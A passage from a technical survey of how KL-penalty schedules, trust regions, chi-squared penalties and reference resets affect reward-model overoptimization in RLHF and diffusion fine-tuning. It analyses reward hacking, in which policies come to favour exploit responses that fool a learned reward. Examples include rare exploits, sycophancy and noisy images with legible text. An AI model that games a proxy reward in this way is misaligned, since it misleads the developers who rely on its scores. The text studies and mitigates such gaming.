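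Shorter steps take more labels to check. To measure the ratio for the step from 1 to 3 with a standard error of 0.1, graders would have to score about 180 responses from each policy. With a step a tenth as long, the predicted gain would be about a tenth as large but the scores would vary just as much, so the same precision would take roughly 100 times as many labels. Very gradual schedules are therefore the hardest to check step by step, and a practical test would compare policies many updates apart. The graders also have to be reliable. The gold judge in Liu and colleagues' experiment gave high scores to invented refusals, so using its scores would have let the exploit through and widened the limit.

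A classical trust-region method rebuilds its model at every new point, but a reward model is usually fitted once, to responses from near the supervised policy. When training moves the centre of the trust region to the current policy, the region where the reward model is accurate doesn't move with it. If the reward model's slope is wrong at the current policy, taking a shorter step doesn't help.

### How reward errors carry over to a new policy

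Let $e(y) = r(y) - v(y)$ be the reward model's error on a response, and suppose that no error is larger than $M$ in size. Moving a small amount of probability from one response to another changes the average error by at most $2M$ times that amount. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) restates Pinsker's inequality, by which the squared total variation distance is at most half the KL divergence. Together these give

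$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e]\big| \;\le\; 2M\,D_{\mathrm{TV}} \;\le\; M\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

If the proxy reward rises by more than the right-hand side, true reward must have risen as well. At 0.02 nats the bound is $0.2M$. At 2 nats it is $2M$, the largest possible difference between two averages that lie between $-M$ and $M$, so beyond that distance the bound adds no information. Picking the best of 1,000 responses reaches about 6 nats.

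The condition is demanding even close to the reference policy. For a small amount of pressure, the tilted policy gains about $\sigma\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ in proxy reward, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward among the reference policy's responses. The guarantee therefore requires $M$, the worst error on any response, to be smaller than $\sigma$. In the three-response example, $\sigma$ is 0.31 and $M$ is 1.5, even after subtracting a constant from the proxy to make $M$ as small as possible. The bound never guarantees an improvement in this example, although true reward rises almost fivefold before it peaks.

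Dividing the movement into small steps doesn't improve the bound. Suppose every update moves the policy by a KL divergence of at most 0.01 nats. Each update can then shift at most 7.1% of the probability and change the average error by at most $0.14M$. After 15 updates, these limits add up to 106% of the probability, so they no longer restrict the total shift. If all the updates push in the same direction, the KL divergence from the starting policy grows roughly with the square of their number, as in Gao and colleagues' runs, and could reach about 2.25 nats rather than $15 \times 0.01 = 0.15$.

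The same is true of clipping. If each response is a single action and every update uses the full allowance to multiply an exploit's probability by 1.2, an exploit that starts with a probability of one in a million makes up half of all responses after 72 updates.

Bounding the total error requires limiting how far the policy moves from the region where the reward model is reliable. Levine and Abbeel (2014) similarly used a KL limit to keep a policy where their estimated model of the environment was valid. Schulman and colleagues note that TRPO differs because it doesn't estimate such a model. The same concern appears in offline reinforcement learning, where the errors are in a learned estimate of future reward.

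### Why chi-squared divergence gives a stronger guarantee

The worst possible error, $M$, is impossible to measure, but developers can estimate a reward model's typical error by labelling some of the reference policy's responses. The *chi-squared divergence* connects that typical error to a new policy:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

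If $s$ is the standard deviation of the error among the reference policy's responses, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e]\big| \;\le\; s\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Chi-squared divergence grows with the probability ratio, whereas KL grows only with its logarithm. For example, two policies can both have a KL divergence of 6.2 nats from the reference policy. The first samples evenly from the best five-hundredth of the reference policy's responses, and its chi-squared divergence is 499. The second raises the probability of a single exploit from one in a million to one half, and its chi-squared divergence is about 250,000. A KL penalty is the same for both policies, but a chi-squared penalty is about 500 times larger for the second. If the learned reward overrates the exploit by 1 and scores all other responses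 correctly, $s$ is 0.001 and the bound for the second policy is 0.5, which equals the rise in average error.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses a bound of this kind to analyse learning from a fixed set of comparisons. It replaces the KL penalty with a mixture of KL and chi-squared. Under a KL penalty, the best policy can multiply a response's probability by as much as $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the range of the reward. Under the mixture, the factor is at most about $1 + R/\beta$. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, that is roughly 21 instead of 485 million.

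In one of their examples, the reference policy gives a safe, mediocre response half of the time. Two other responses, one excellent and one bad, each have probability $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. The data quite often contain neither, so the learned reward may confuse the two. If it does, and $n = 1{,}000$, a KL-penalized policy at $\beta \approx 0.07$ gives the bad response half of the time, compared with once in 2,000 for the reference policy. A larger $\beta$ reduces this but leaves more probability on a common but worthless response. With the best coefficient for each method, the mixed penalty approaches the quality of the safe response far faster than the KL penalty does as the data grow.

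Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn the same idea into a lower bound on true reward. Let $c$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward among the reference policy's responses. Let $\Delta r$ and $\Delta v$ be the gains in average proxy and true reward over the reference policy, and $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_v$ the standard deviations of the two rewards under it. Then

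$$\frac{\Delta v}{\sigma_v} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{c}\left(\frac{\Delta r}{\sigma_r} - \sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

In the three-response example, where $c = 0.95$, the bound is remarkably accurate:

| $L$ | Proxy gain | $\chi^2$ | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 2.3 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 17.6 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 1.12 | 104 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
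| 5 | 1.46 | 341 | −0.29 | −0.29 |

The guaranteed gain and the true reward peak at about the same optimization pressure, so a developer who knew $c$ could stop near the right point without labelling any of the trained policy's responses. The bound is this tight because all of the error is in one response.

But the calculation depends on knowing $c$. The exploit appears once in a thousand responses, so a labelled sample of 500 would miss it 61% of the time. In that case, the developer would see only the other two responses, on which proxy and true reward agree perfectly, and would estimate $c = 1$ and conclude that all of the proxy gain was real. A chi-squared penalty is good at preventing a policy from making a rare response much more common, but the developer still has to set its strength by estimating errors that may be too rare to appear in the sample.

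Laidlaw and colleagues tested the chi-squared penalty in several environments with five random seeds each, and reported the median true reward at each method's best coefficient. In the language-model task, which used a larger reward model as the true reward, the starting policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. Training with the KL penalty raised it to 16.81, and with the chi-squared penalty to 16.94. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs, 0.27, so the better evidence for chi-squared is that its runs varied less between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.07.

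In a simulated insulin-dosing task, what the penalty measured mattered more than which divergence it used. Penalizing changes in the policy's choices failed to improve on the starting policy with either divergence, because small changes in dose added up to dangerous glucose levels. Penalizing changes in how often the policy reached each combination of situation and action cut the average loss by about a third. The two penalties are equivalent for single chatbot responses, but not for agents that take many steps.

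The penalty weight that this theory recommends, $\sigma_r\sqrt{1-c^2}$, does not depend on training time, so the theory gives no reason to start with a strong penalty and relax it while the reward model and the reference policy stay the same. New labels that showed a higher correlation $c$ would justify a weaker penalty.

### Mirror descent and coverage collapse

A trust region becomes a KL penalty of the familiar kind if the penalty measures distance from a recent policy. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Trust-PCL*, used a running average of past policies for this purpose and calculated the penalty coefficient from a chosen KL limit, because a coefficient that suits the rewards early in training may not suit them later. When the reference is always the latest policy, the method is called *mirror descent*, and an exact step of size $\eta$ gives

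$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta r(y)} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi_t(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,e^{t\eta r(y)}$$

After $t$ steps, the policy is the tilted policy at pressure $L = t\eta$. Exact trust-region steps therefore move the policy along the same curve as lowering $\beta$ does.

Real training takes gradient steps, which can move the model off this curve. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove that the resulting difference can be very large. They study REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method behind PPO and GRPO, in a deliberately easy setting: there is one prompt, each response has its own adjustable score, and the algorithm knows the exact gradient. The starting model already gives an optimal response at least one time in six.

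The expected reward can keep rising while the probability of an optimal response becomes exponentially small, which is called *coverage collapse*. On a reward constructed to show this, REINFORCE needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ to come within $\varepsilon$ of the highest possible reward and stay there. Sampling a handful of responses from the starting model and keeping the best would have solved the same problem.

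This happens because a gradient step favours responses that are already common. On the tilt curve, a response's log-probability changes at a rate equal to its reward minus the average reward. A gradient step with a learning rate of 1 changes the response's score by that difference multiplied by its current probability. Suppose the best response has reward 1 and probability 1/6, a decent one has reward 0.9 and probability 1/2, and the remaining probability is spread thinly over a huge number of responses with zero reward. The average reward is 0.62, so the step raises the best response's score by 0.064 and the decent one's by 0.142. The average increase, weighted by probability, is 0.081, so the best response loses probability while the decent one gains it. The best response eventually falls to about 0.2% before slowly recovering. In the theorem's construction, the loss is exponentially worse.

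A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent the collapse if it is weak enough to let the policy get within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum. Getting that close requires $\beta$ of order $\varepsilon$ or smaller, and a penalty this weak pulls the policy back strongly only once the optimal responses have almost disappeared. A stronger fixed penalty would prevent the collapse but keep the policy far from the maximum.

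Huang and colleagues avoid this trade-off by using a strong penalty and repeatedly resetting the reference to the latest policy. Each stage is easy to solve because its target is nearby, and the improvements accumulate across stages. In the same construction, the number of steps a simplified PPO with resets needs grows only as about $1/\varepsilon^3$. In this analysis, clipping limits how many samples training needs but doesn't replace the penalty.

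The general theorem requires every stage to end very close to its exact target. If this holds, then for most prompts the policy's rate of optimal responses never falls below half the starting model's rate. For a starting model that succeeds one time in six, with $\eta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 1/64$, the proof uses 160 stages and allows an error of about 0.00000002 nats in each. The full results for simplified PPO also assume that training adjusts only a linear layer on top of fixed features. No large training run meets these conditions, though the explanation may still apply to such runs.

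The theory assumes that the reward function used in training is correct, and it calls a response optimal if it has the highest reward under that function. If the function is a flawed proxy, the highest-scoring responses may be exploits, and the theorem then guarantees that training won't lose them. In the small example, suppose the response with a reward of 1 is an exploit and the decent one is legitimate. Plain gradient ascent would suppress the exploit for a long time by accident, while a strong penalty with frequent resets would make it steadily more common. The result is good evidence that moving gradually can optimize a reward better, but it offers no protection against reward hacking, so experiments with resets have to measure true reward separately.

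## How has the KL coefficient been varied during training?

Most rules that developers have tried for changing $\beta$ adjust it based on measurements taken during the run, such as the KL divergence or the proxy reward, instead of following a fixed schedule. Several raise $\beta$ late in training, which reduces the optimization pressure when annealing would increase it.

### Feedback on the KL divergence

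The controller that Ziegler and colleagues used to hold the KL divergence near a target works by small proportional corrections. If $D_t$ is the measured divergence from the reference policy at step $t$ and $D^*$ is the target, then

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{D_t - D^*}{D^*},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + K e_t)$$

The rule clips the relative error $e_t$ to between −0.2 and 0.2 and uses $K = 0.1$. Suppose the target is 6 nats and the measured divergence is 9. The relative error is 0.5, which the rule clips to 0.2, so $\beta$ grows by a factor of 1.02. If the divergence stayed that high, $\beta$ would double in 35 steps.

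At the start of a run the divergence is zero, so the clipped error is −0.2 and $\beta$ shrinks by 2% per step, halving every 34 steps. $\beta$ keeps falling, as it would under an annealing schedule, until the divergence reaches the target, and it rises if the divergence exceeds the target.

It also tends to overshoot, because $\beta$ is still falling as the policy approaches the target. This happens to the idealized learner in the earlier three-response example when the step size is 0.1, $\beta$ starts at 1, and the target is 1.19 nats, where true reward peaks. The divergence reaches the target around step 78. By then $\beta$ has dropped to 0.22, but holding the policy at the target would take 0.35. The divergence climbs to about 1.67 nats over the next 20 steps, and true reward falls from 0.49 to 0.46 before the rule pulls the policy back.

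Ziegler and colleagues used the controller to make runs comparable, and did not test whether it reduced reward hacking. Later users had mixed results. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), the reward in a PPO run with an adaptive coefficient began to drop midway. The paper's explanation is that the policy had moved so far that the KL term dominated the reward. Without KL control, PPO reached a higher reward at a much larger divergence, but the scores came from the same reward model, so the comparison doesn't measure true reward. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) also used adaptive control, but the controller evidently didn't prevent large divergences on its own. The paper discarded every run that ended above 20 nats because large divergences had tended to go with repetitive reward hacking.

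Many teams went back to a constant KL coefficient. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that human ratings of InstructGPT were best with a coefficient of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* that TRL, an open-source training library, deleted its adaptive controller in a rewrite. The open-instruct library now uses a static $\beta$ of 0.05.

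### Feedback on the reward

A KL target is useful against overoptimization only if someone knows the divergence at which true reward peaks. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, instead looked for the proxy score at which it peaks, which they call the *proxy point*, and trained the policy to stay there. For a single reward, their most successful version keeps the policy as close to the reference as possible while requiring its average proxy reward to equal a threshold $\theta$. It does this with a *Lagrange multiplier* $\xi$, an adjustable weight on the requirement:

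$$\max_\pi\,\min_\xi\;\; -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \xi\,\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \theta\big), \qquad \xi_{t+1} = \xi_t + \alpha\,\big(\theta - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[r]\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a learning rate. While $\xi$ is positive, dividing the objective by $\xi$ gives the usual penalized objective with $\beta = 1/\xi$. So $\beta$ falls while the proxy reward is below the threshold and rises once it is above, loosening and tightening the penalty as the KL controller does. In practice, Moskovitz and colleagues squash the multiplier $\xi$ to lie between −1 and 1, so it can turn negative, and training then pushes the proxy reward down.

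Like any other stopping point, the threshold has to be based on measurements of true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small numerical example with two proxies that have the same largest error, 0.9. As optimization pressure increases under the first proxy, true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67, then falls to 0.40. Under the second, true reward falls from the start because the proxy most overrates an output that is already common. The proxy score rises in both cases, so a developer who watched only that score could not tell that it was best to stop late in the first case and immediately in the second.

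Moskovitz and colleagues used two rewards to train GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. One measured word overlap with the human reply, and the other checked whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. They used the average of six measures of wording and variety in place of true reward, chosen because this average rose and then fell as either reward increased. The experiment can therefore test whether the method stops at a known kind of peak, but not whether people would prefer the results.

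To locate the peak, they trained unpenalized policies on each reward separately, with five seeds each, and fitted a surface to the evaluation scores. Because the rewards were correlated, the best pair of thresholds differed from the two separate peaks, and using the joint pair worked better. Holding both rewards at these thresholds gave the best final evaluation score, beating ordinary PPO with a KL penalty, whose reward weights they had chosen from the same number of preliminary runs. The constrained method was also more stable when they trained for three times as long. A version that maximized the rewards but capped them at the thresholds did worse, apparently because its training was unstable.

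The thresholds had to be fairly accurate. Performance rose faster at first but levelled off lower when they were 10% too low, and the policy optimized the rewards past the point where they were useful when they were 10% too high. Moskovitz and colleagues also tried to avoid the preliminary runs with a search that adjusted the thresholds within a single run, using occasional evaluation scores. This saved a lot of computation but sometimes settled on a local optimum, and they caution that the range of achievable thresholds was small enough for the search to start near a good solution.

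The method did less well in a later test with larger models. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against proxies of 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters and used an 8-billion-parameter gold model. The constraint kept the proxy reward near its threshold, but the gold reward kept changing, and the multiplier made training unstable. In theory, the gold reward should stop changing once training has converged, because only one policy reaches a given proxy reward with the smallest possible KL divergence. In practice, a policy can drift among responses with the same proxy reward but different true rewards, so a proxy-reward threshold isn't a reliable stopping point.

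Dai and colleagues argue that the penalty should depend on whether the reward model was trained on similar text. Their method lowers the estimated value of tokens that are very unlikely under the reward model's training data. The reward model agreed with the gold model about 76% of the time when both responses in a pair avoided such tokens, compared with 58% when both contained them. With this method, the gold reward kept rising at divergences where a KL penalty had failed.

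### Changing $\beta$ from batch to batch in DPO

In DPO, a larger $\beta$ has two effects that can work against each other. Let $M$ be the policy's log-probability margin between the preferred and the rejected response, measured relative to the reference policy. The loss for one comparison is $-\log\sigma(\beta M)$, and its slope at the start, where $M = 0$, is proportional to $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ therefore makes the first updates larger under plain gradient descent. But if people prefer one response with probability $p$, the loss is smallest at

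$$M^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For $p = 0.73$, this margin is 10 nats at $\beta = 0.1$ and 5 nats at $\beta = 0.2$. So a larger $\beta$ can move the policy faster in a short run even though it leaves the policy closer to the reference in a long one.

*β-DPO* (2024) adjusts the coefficient for each batch of comparisons:

$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \beta_0\,\big[1 + m\,(\bar{M} - M_0)\big]$$

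Here $\bar{M}$ is the batch's average margin, $M_0$ is a threshold and $m$ sets the strength of the adjustment. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) explains that batches with large margins get a higher, more conservative coefficient. Whether this amounts to a schedule depends on the threshold. If $M_0$ stayed fixed, $\beta$ would tend to rise during training as the margins grew. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes $M_0$ as a running average over recent batches, in which case $\beta$ mostly fluctuates around $\beta_0$.

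With the batch rule, win rates rose from 50.2% to 57.7% on one mixture of good and poor data and from 29.2% to 34.9% on another. On the second mixture, adjusting $\beta$ separately for each comparison lowered the win rate to 16.8%, apparently because outliers pushed $\beta$ to extremes. These win rates measure response quality, not reward hacking.

Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, compared a feedback rule directly with an annealed $\beta$. The rule, DualLoop-DPO, multiplies a base coefficient by $1 + 4H$, where $H$ measures the model's uncertainty on the current batch, so an uncertainty of 0.5 triples it. A slower loop changes the base coefficient according to a smoothed KL divergence $\bar{D}$:

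$$\beta_{\text{base}} \leftarrow \beta_{\text{base}}\,\exp\!\left(0.01\,\frac{\bar{D} - D^*}{D^*}\right)$$

The target $D^*$ was 0.04. Like Ziegler and colleagues' controller, the slow loop raises $\beta$ when the divergence is too high. But Chai argues that a high $\beta$ causes excessive drift from the reference. That may well be right in a run this short, with 120 steps on about 300 comparisons. If so, the slow loop would push the divergence in the wrong direction.

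Two language models judged responses to 200 prompts. They preferred DualLoop-DPO to a tuned static $\beta$ 86.3% of the time, to an annealed $\beta$ 86.0% of the time, and to the untrained model 87.0% of the time. They preferred it to two other dynamic rules, one of them β-DPO, about 77.5% of the time, though in these comparisons one judge preferred it 91% of the time and the other 64%.

The annealed policy's margin over the static baseline is hard to reconcile with Chai's other results. In an earlier comparison on 50 prompts, the policy trained with a static $\beta$ of 0.2 beat the untrained model 92% of the time according to one judge and 84% according to the other, averaging 88%. The annealed policy beat the static one 86% of the time, so under the Bradley-Terry model it should have beaten the untrained model about 98% of the time, but it won only 87%. All the training runs used a single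 random seed, and Chai does not specify how the annealed coefficient changed.

The sycophancy test is the closest of these experiments to a test of hacking, and the judges preferred DualLoop-DPO to the annealed version 76% of the time. On safety prompts, DualLoop-DPO did better than the static and annealed versions but lost to the untrained model about 70% of the time. None of the comparisons matched the policies on KL divergence.

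### Penalizing some samples more than others

Image generators can learn to hack rewards, as chatbots do. A model rewarded for rendering requested text correctly may produce legible words on a noisy, blurred picture. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tries to prevent this by applying the KL penalty only to suspicious images. It calculates the share of the other images in the batch that each image outscores on the proxy reward, then subtracts the average of the same measure on two other reward models. An image that outscores 95% of the batch on the proxy but only 30% and 40% on the other two gets a suspicion score of 0.60. The penalty initially applies to the 10% of images with the highest suspicion scores.

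That share increases by a tenth if the batch's average suspicion is higher than at any time in the last 20 epochs, and drops by a tenth if it is lower than at any time in that window. But this adjustment probably doesn't track hacking well. Under any scorer that produces no ties, images beat the same average fraction of the other images, just under one half. The average suspicion therefore stays near zero however much the reward models disagree, and changes only when images tie. If more images tie for the top proxy score as training proceeds, the rule would loosen the penalty. GARDO also resets its reference policy regularly, which lets the model move further.

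He and colleagues measured hacking with image scorers that were not part of the training reward. Two of these also fed the suspicion score, so HPSv3, a model of human preferences that did not, is better evidence. In one task, the proxy reward checked whether images contained the right objects, counts, colours and positions:

| Training | Proxy reward | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 |
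| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 |
| Constant $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO without its diversity bonus | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 |

At the same proxy reward, GARDO lost much less quality than unpenalized training, so its benefit didn't come only from optimizing the proxy less. Part of the benefit came from a bonus for varied images. The constant penalty gave the best HPSv3 score but a much lower proxy reward. Without results for unpenalized runs stopped early, it is unclear how much of that score was due to the penalty. With a different training algorithm, GARDO reached a proxy reward of 0.95 and an HPSv3 score of 12.17 after 400 steps, compared with 0.72 and 11.51 for a constant $\beta$ of 0.04. These experiments support penalizing selectively, but they don't separate the effect of the gate from that of the resets.

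Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, vary the penalty with each image's own reward. Their method compares rewards only among images made for the same prompt, which removes the unknown normalizing constant $Z_L$ from the calculation. It also includes an anchor to the original model, with a strength of

$$\hat{\beta}(x) = r(x)\,\beta_{\text{init}}, \qquad 0 \le r(x) \le 1$$

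The anchor lets low-scoring images change freely but strongly restrains high-scoring ones. If the average reward rises from 0.63 to 0.93 during training, the average anchor strengthens by almost half without a preset schedule. Zhu and colleagues intend this to speed up early learning and later keep the policy from exploiting flaws in the reward. Unlike GARDO's gate, the anchor does not distinguish an excellent image from an exploit with the same proxy reward.

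Compared with a constant anchor, the varying anchor made training faster with little loss of image quality, but the paper does not report that it reduced hacking. The complete method did preserve quality on scorers outside the training reward. But in the text-rendering task, an existing method with an ordinary KL penalty did equally well, with 92% text accuracy for both and preference scores of 0.282 for the existing method and 0.281 for the new one, so the new method's main advantage was faster training.

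### Removing the penalty

Many developers of reasoning models and agents have stopped using the KL penalty. Lambert reports that GLM-5 was trained without it to speed up improvement, and that the Kimi models from K2 to K3 used neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert's team found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe set $\beta$ to zero.

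Part of the reason is the kind of reward. Lambert argues that rewards from checking an answer are much less prone to overoptimization than those from a learned reward model, so there is less need to stay near the starting policy. Another reason is that the main source of instability has changed. An agent may act for 20 or more turns, and by the time training uses those turns, the policy that produced them may be several updates old. Mismatches between the generation and training software, which caused problems in Tang and colleagues' run, add to the instability. In TMax, instabilities became more common after 10 turns and did not occur below 5. Newer recipes therefore ignore tokens whose probabilities under the training and sampling policies differ too much. Like PPO's clipping, this does not cap the total distance from the starting policy.

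Some recipes, including those in *Ring-Zero* and *Scaling Up RL*, kept the KL term for at least part of training. The argument for removing it is based on learning speed and stability, and is weaker when the checker has loopholes. In Zhao and colleagues' programming experiment, for example, a constant KL penalty prevented reward hacking.

### Loosen late or tighten late?

Annealing $\beta$ is based on the assumption that a policy needs more freedom as it improves. Ackermann and colleagues divided $\beta$ by the stage number, and robotics researchers have similarly annealed penalties. Several of the rules above are instead based on the assumption that a policy becomes less trustworthy as its proxy reward rises.

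| Rule | What changes the penalty | Pressure over a typical run | What the experiments measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL controller | distance from the reference | rises, then falls after an overshoot | proxy reward and KL |
| Proxy-reward threshold | proxy reward | rises, then falls above the threshold | hacking, with a constructed metric and a gold model |
| Batch rule for DPO | preference margin | varies by batch | win rates |
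| DualLoop-DPO | uncertainty and KL | varies by batch, with a slow correction | win rates, including a sycophancy test |
| GARDO's gate | disagreement between scorers | falls on suspicious images, while resets allow more movement | hacking, with outside image scorers |
| Reward-scaled anchor | each image's proxy reward | falls as rewards improve | hacking for the whole method, speed for the anchor |
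| No penalty | nothing | constant | mostly reward and stability |

The two views are compatible if they apply to different parts of the tilt curve. More pressure helps until true reward peaks, and less pressure helps after that. The KL controller and the proxy-reward threshold can increase or decrease pressure, but only around a point someone has chosen with knowledge of true reward.

Tightening the penalty can also repair damage, at least in exact theory. In the three-response example, a policy at $L = 5$ has a true reward of −0.19. Raising $\beta$ to 0.35 returns the reward to its peak of 0.49, and with a step size of 0.1 the remaining difference in pressure halves about every 19 steps. A real policy may not recover so easily, because training can't reinforce good responses that the policy has stopped producing. If so, stopping the loosening before the peak would be safer than tightening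 after it, but none of these studies compared the two at equal KL divergence with a measure of true reward.

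## Is it better to weaken the penalty or to move the reference policy?

In the most direct test so far, moving the reference policy produced more true reward than gradually weakening the penalty, and both did better than a constant penalty. But that test used one small model and one task. On a second task, moving the reference had no clear advantage over a tuned constant penalty. Exact theory predicts no difference, because both approaches pass through the same policies.

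### The equivalence

Suppose that training runs in rounds with a constant $\beta$. Each round continues until the policy reaches its optimum, and that policy then becomes the reference for the next round. Each round is then an exact mirror-descent step of size $1/\beta$, so after $k$ rounds the policy is

$$\pi_k(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta} \;=\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/(\beta/k)}$$

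Ackermann and colleagues point out that this is also the optimum of a single round with the original reference and a coefficient of $\beta/k$. Every completed round adds $1/\beta$ to the pressure $L$, so a schedule that keeps the original reference and uses $\beta/i$ in round $i$ reaches the same policy at the end of every round.

In the three-response example, resets with $\beta = 1$ give:

| Round | KL from the reference in use (nats) | KL from the original reference (nats) | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
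|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 1.35 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 2.66 | 1.22 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 4.17 | 1.56 | −0.19 |

True reward peaks shortly before the end of the third round. Two more resets carry the policy so far past this peak that its true reward ends up below the original reference's 0.10, even though the divergence that the penalty measures never exceeds 0.19 nats. A developer who resets the reference should therefore also measure the distance from the original policy and have a rule for when to stop.

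The equivalence assumes that every round converges. For the idealized learner described earlier, each step closes a fraction $\eta\beta$ of the remaining gap to the current round's optimum. Resets keep $\beta$ fixed, so every round converges equally fast, while the schedule shrinks $\beta$, so later rounds converge more slowly. With $\eta = 0.1$ and five rounds of 20 steps, the resets end at $L = 4.39$ with a true reward of 0.10, and the schedule ends at $L = 3.64$ with a true reward of 0.38. The schedule's reward is higher only because it has moved less far past the peak. If both runs had stopped before the peak, the same lag would have made the resets look better. Comparing the two methods after equal numbers of steps is therefore not enough.

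### The test on summaries

Ackermann and colleagues trained policies to summarize Reddit posts, using an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of the true reward. They fit proxy reward models to the gold model's labels on 278,496 pairs of summaries. They trained the policies with a variant of GRPO, using either a constant KL penalty to a fixed reference or a reference reset every 200 steps. They tuned $\beta$ separately for the two methods. For the open 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, they tried values from 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets.

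The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's summary to the human-written one:

| Model | Before reinforcement learning (%) | Constant penalty (%) | Penalty with resets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Resets raised the win rate by about 16 points for the two smallest models and 8 for the larger Pythia model. They made no real difference for the larger Qwen model, which already did very well with a constant penalty. The smaller Pythia model with resets beat the larger one without them. The win rates have no error bars, but three of the four differences are large.

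For the smaller Pythia model, Ackermann and colleagues plotted gold score against KL divergence from the initial policy and found that no constant $\beta$ matched the resets. This is evidence that resets raised the KL-reward frontier rather than simply stopping at a better point on the same curve. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a constant penalty did not raise the frontier.

The other comparison matches the runs on proxy reward. Five rounds at $\beta = 0.3$ should end at the same policy as one long round at $\beta = 0.06$, so Ackermann and colleagues trained one policy each way. They compared the two after 1,200 steps, at the end of the sixth round rather than the fifth, so the exactly equivalent coefficient would have been 0.05. This matters little because the measured proxy rewards were similar. The gold reward was clearly higher with resets. Two policies with about the same proxy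 reward therefore differed in true reward because of the path training took, and a schedule would have to produce such a difference to help in the strong sense.

### The falling coefficient

If resets helped only by relaxing the penalty, lowering $\beta$ should have worked equally well. Ackermann and colleagues tested this with the schedule from the equivalence, using $\beta/i$ in round $i$ and keeping the original reference. This did notably better than a constant $\beta$ but not as well as the resets.

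They attribute the remaining gap to which policy the penalty pulls towards. After a reset, a strong penalty holds the policy near the good region it found in the previous round. Under the schedule, the penalty still pulls towards the original policy, and more weakly each round, so nothing in particular keeps the policy in that region.

This is the best direct evidence for annealing $\beta$ in language models, but it covers only the smaller Pythia model on the summarization task. The schedule's later rounds also converge more slowly, which could explain part of the gap between the schedule and the resets. A fairer test would lengthen each round as $\beta$ falls and compare the policies at equal KL divergence.

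In runs of 1,500 steps, longer rounds between resets gave a better trade-off between gold reward and KL divergence, so the benefit doesn't seem to come from resetting often. However, Ackermann and colleagues thought rounds of 400 steps took too much compute. They also found that training had to continue well after the proxy reward had levelled off, so resets needed many more gradient steps than a constant penalty.

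### Are flat regions of the reward more accurate?

The theory of coverage collapse gives one reason why resets might help, but it predicts better optimization of the reward used in training, so it can't explain a higher gold reward at a similar proxy reward. Ackermann and colleagues suggest instead that the extra steps at the end of each round move the policy to a region where the reward model makes fewer mistakes.

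Their argument starts from a known side effect of gradient training. Training that continues after the reward has levelled off tends to drift towards *flat* maxima, where small changes to the model's weights hardly lower the average reward. The same changes would lower it a lot at a *sharp* maximum.

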